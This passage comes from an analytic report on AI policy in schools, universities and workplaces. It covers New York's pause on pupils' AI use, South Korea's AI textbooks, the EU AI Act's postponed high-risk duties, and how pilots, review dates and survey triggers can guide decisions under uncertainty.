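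*NYC's DOE AI Ban?* (Hidalgo, 2026) credits a parents' campaign with forcing the decision. Los Angeles has also restricted pupils' use of AI, and *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use* (Klein, 2026) describes a growing national movement. Political pressure therefore seems to have influenced the timing more than new data on use or harm.

The 2026 pause improves on the 2023 block in one respect, because it runs for a single school year and someone will have to decide what comes next. That decision will be hard to base on evidence, because every school below ninth grade paused at the same time, leaving no similar schools to compare them with. Researchers could compare eighth graders with ninth graders, but most ninth graders have just moved to a new school, which changes much besides their access to AI. If the city lifts the pause in 2027, it could do so first in randomly chosen schools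 and compare their results with the rest.

The pause is also a rare chance to see whether use continues after the rules change, which is the hardest test of permanence. If New York's middle schoolers still use chatbots for homework as much as those elsewhere, their use doesn't depend on school.

### South Korea's textbooks and other national programmes

South Korea committed far more and found it harder to reverse its decision. In March 2025 its schools began using AI digital textbooks, software that adapts exercises to each pupil, in English, mathematics and computing. That August the National Assembly changed the law to reclassify them from official textbooks to supplementary material. By then, publishers had paid to develop them, and the state had paid to train teachers and equip classrooms.

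Under the rule, the programme needed a high *p* because *C* was large and mostly unrecoverable. Here *p* was the chance that parents, teachers and the next parliamentary majority would keep supporting these particular books, which was a good deal lower than the chance that AI would still be around. The episode is weak evidence about whether pupils will keep using chatbots, because they started using them without any legislation.

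Estonia started smaller. Its AI Leap programme began in September 2025 by giving AI tools to about 20,000 upper secondary pupils and training their teachers, with plans to add more groups later. Software licences are easier to give up than a national textbook system. Beijing's city government has required schools to teach at least eight hours of AI a year since autumn 2025. Those lessons should keep some of their value even if pupils stop using chatbots, because adults will still meet AI in hiring, banking and the news. This resembles the fourth row of the table, where part of the cost is never lost.

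### Universities' assessment rules

Some measures require so little work that universities can take them now, whether or not they expect AI use to last. One is to explain the existing rules. Contractor and Reyes found that 19% of students at Middlebury College thought the AI rules in their courses were unclear, and that only 31% knew how to cite AI properly. A page of guidance for each assignment would take a lecturer an afternoon to write and another to rewrite a year later.

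Changing the assessments themselves costs more, and a university that relies on only one kind may choose the wrong one. Stephenson and Armstrong recommend AI-free assessments alongside others in which lecturers expect students to use AI. The University of Sydney has done roughly this since 2025, with secure, supervised assessments and open ones in which students may use AI. This is Collingridge's advice in practice, since a university that runs both kinds can shift the balance between them without starting again, though it has to pay for both.

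A complete ban is easy to announce, but Contractor and Reyes warn that if AI really helps students learn, a ban would do the most harm to those who gain the most from AI. The computing course in Auckland shows that universities can also sharply increase AI use by changing what they expect. A university that wants to know how much AI its students would choose to use should therefore measure that before it changes the rules.

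### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets duties according to how risky a use is. Annex III lists high-risk uses. In education, these include deciding school and university admissions, marking students' work and watching for cheating in tests, but not explaining photosynthesis to a pupil who asks a chatbot. At work, they include selecting job applicants, influencing promotion or dismissal, and monitoring performance.

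These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives the current dates:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, including most systems that infer emotions at work or in education |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act's other rules |
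| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III, including education and employment |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

One reason for the 16-month delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. Firms that follow an official standard can presume they comply with the law. The standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management.

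The delay resembles the case in the last row of the earlier table. Without standards, each firm has to guess what the law requires and may have to redo the work, so waiting could cut the cost of complying. That argument holds only if the standards arrive in time, and the record so far isn't encouraging. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the changes were mostly cosmetic and that Brussels only gave itself more time. Meanwhile, the wait harms people such as a job applicant whom a faulty system rejects in 2027.

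Whether AI use is permanent hardly matters to duties of this kind. Most of their cost arises when somebody uses a high-risk system, so if firms stopped using AI to choose staff, most of the cost would stop too. A government can regulate a harm that is happening now without knowing whether use will last, but it does need to know before it spends money it can't recover.

### Commit, wait or act in steps

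A government or university facing a large cost can commit now, wait for evidence, or start small and decide on the rest later. The next table uses the expensive measure again, with ten further years of benefit if use continues. The small start is a pilot that costs 1 and brings no benefit in its first year, but what the institution learns from it cuts the later cost of the full measure from 10 to 7.

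| Chance that use lasts | Commit now | Wait | Pilot, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −2 | 3 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 6 | 6.8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 10.7 |

The pilot does best in two of the three cases and nearly ties in the other. The numbers are invented, and a pilot that produced less information would do worse. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a theoretical paper, the venture investor Tewari (2026) derives the general condition that a pilot beats waiting exactly when the expected value of what the organisation learns exceeds the pilot's cost. Here that means 3*p* > 1, so the pilot is better when *p* is above one third. Many pilots would fail this test, because trials run by enthusiasts with extra staff reveal little about an ordinary school.

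Tewari also finds that faster progress in AI can be a reason to delay full deployment. An organisation that builds a system around this year's models may get only part of next year's improvement, while one that waits or runs a pilot can start with the better version. This reason to wait is weaker if the organisation can swap models without rebuilding the system.

This kind of flexibility can be worth more than a discount. Suppose a university can buy a five-year chatbot licence for 400 or a yearly one for 100. The five-year licence is 20% cheaper if the university uses the product for all five years. But if there is an 80% chance each year that it will want the same product the next year, it can expect to pay for about 3.4 years under the yearly licence, or 336. The five-year licence is cheaper on average only if that chance is above 89%. The chance that the university will keep using generative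 AI of some kind may well be that high, but the chance that it will keep the same product may not be, given how easily customers have moved between suppliers.

Some policies can't be introduced or tested in stages. A country can't run half of a national examination, and a trial in 50 schools won't show how employers will treat the new certificate. Repeated reviews also wear people out, and teachers who expect a policy to change next summer have little reason to learn it. Where a harm is severe and hard to reverse, a firm early rule may be better than a series of experiments. Even then, Parson argues that rules adopted with so little knowledge must include ways to tighten, loosen or redirect them. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) similarly advises governments to act on the best evidence available, state what they don't know, monitor the results and revise.

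### Review dates and triggers

Policies work best with both a review date, when somebody must look at the policy again, and a trigger, the figure at which it would change. A review with no agreed figure tends to end in renewal, and people may never check the figure if no date is set.

Suppose an education ministry buys chatbot licences for 50 schools for a year. Before the scheme starts, the ministry could announce that it will extend it if at least three-quarters of the pupils who used the tool in the first month still use it weekly at the end, and if they do no worse than other pupils in a test without AI. It would end the scheme if weekly use fell below half or the test results were worse, and otherwise continue it for one more year in the same schools. The people who ran the scheme shouldn't conduct the review. Genus and Stirling report Collingridge's warning that experts attached to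 an established technology find ways to avoid criticism of it.

Several of the existing statistics could serve as triggers, though none was designed for the job.

| Statistic | Decision it could trigger | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| RPS: workers using generative AI for their jobs | Expanding or cutting training | Small changes may be noise |
| Census Bureau: firms using AI | Reviewing support for business | Covers all AI, and the wording changed twice within a year |
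| RAND: pupils using AI for homework | Reviewing school rules | Doesn't cover use outside homework |
| HEPI: students who paste in AI text | Reviewing assessment | Students may hide it |
| Ramp: businesses paying for AI | Early warning only | Covers one company's customers, and the method changes |

HEPI's headline figure would make a poor trigger for policy because it counts anyone who has ever used AI. Estimates based on the vocabulary of published papers arrive too late. Britain's Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade asks firms what share of their staff use AI, how often, in which parts of the business and how much they spend on it. The answers come closer to measuring dependence than a yes-or-no adoption rate does, so they would help policymakers judge whether firms could cope without AI. The survey has run only once a year, which is too infrequent for early warning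 but about right for a regular policy review.

A trigger also has to allow for chance. Suppose 45% of workers really use generative AI, and a training programme comes up for review if the RPS shows less than 43%. With about 3,700 workers in each round, and weights that double the variance, a reading that low would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Over four quarterly surveys, the risk of at least one false alarm is about 16%. Requiring two low readings in a row cuts that risk to around 0.5%, but delays the review by three months.

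The August 2026 reading of 40.5% would have triggered the single-reading version. The two-reading version could not be triggered until the next survey. A ministry would be sensible to wait for that survey too, because the share of firms using AI rose over the same summer.

Once money or regulation depends on a figure, people have reasons to influence it. Firms might deny using AI if admitting it brought new obligations, and companies that sell AI might promote free trials in the month of the survey. Using two independent measures makes the results harder to manipulate.

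### What statistical agencies would need to collect

Most survey questions are about whether people use AI, and very few are about whether they have stopped. The cheapest way to measure stopping may be to use answers the Census Bureau already collects. It surveys the same firms every 12 weeks, so it could report how many firms that said they used AI in one round said they didn't in the next. If 20,000 firms reply, a quarter of them use AI, and half of those answer again 12 weeks later, the bureau would have 2,500 users to follow. An exit rate of 10% would then have a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points. Some apparent exits would be mistakes on the form or two-week periods in which a firm happened not to use AI, and a third answer from the same firm would help identify these.

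Agencies would also need to ask those who have stopped using the tools why they stopped, since a firm that found a cheaper alternative needs a different policy response from one that was disappointed with the results. They should ask about generative AI separately from other AI, and about hours or tasks as well as whether respondents use it at all. Asking what respondents would do if the tools were unavailable for a month would measure dependence more directly than anything in the current surveys. Surveys of workers should also ask whether they chose the tool or their employer required it.

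Schools need the most attention because the best figures on pupils and students come from outside government. Governments could survey the same pupils in the same month each school year.

When an agency changes a survey question, it should ask a random half of the sample the old version and the other half the new one for at least one round, as Bick and colleagues did in August 2025. Otherwise, a change in wording could start or stop a policy that depends on the figure. A law that ties a policy to a survey figure should specify the exact question and what happens if the agency drops it.
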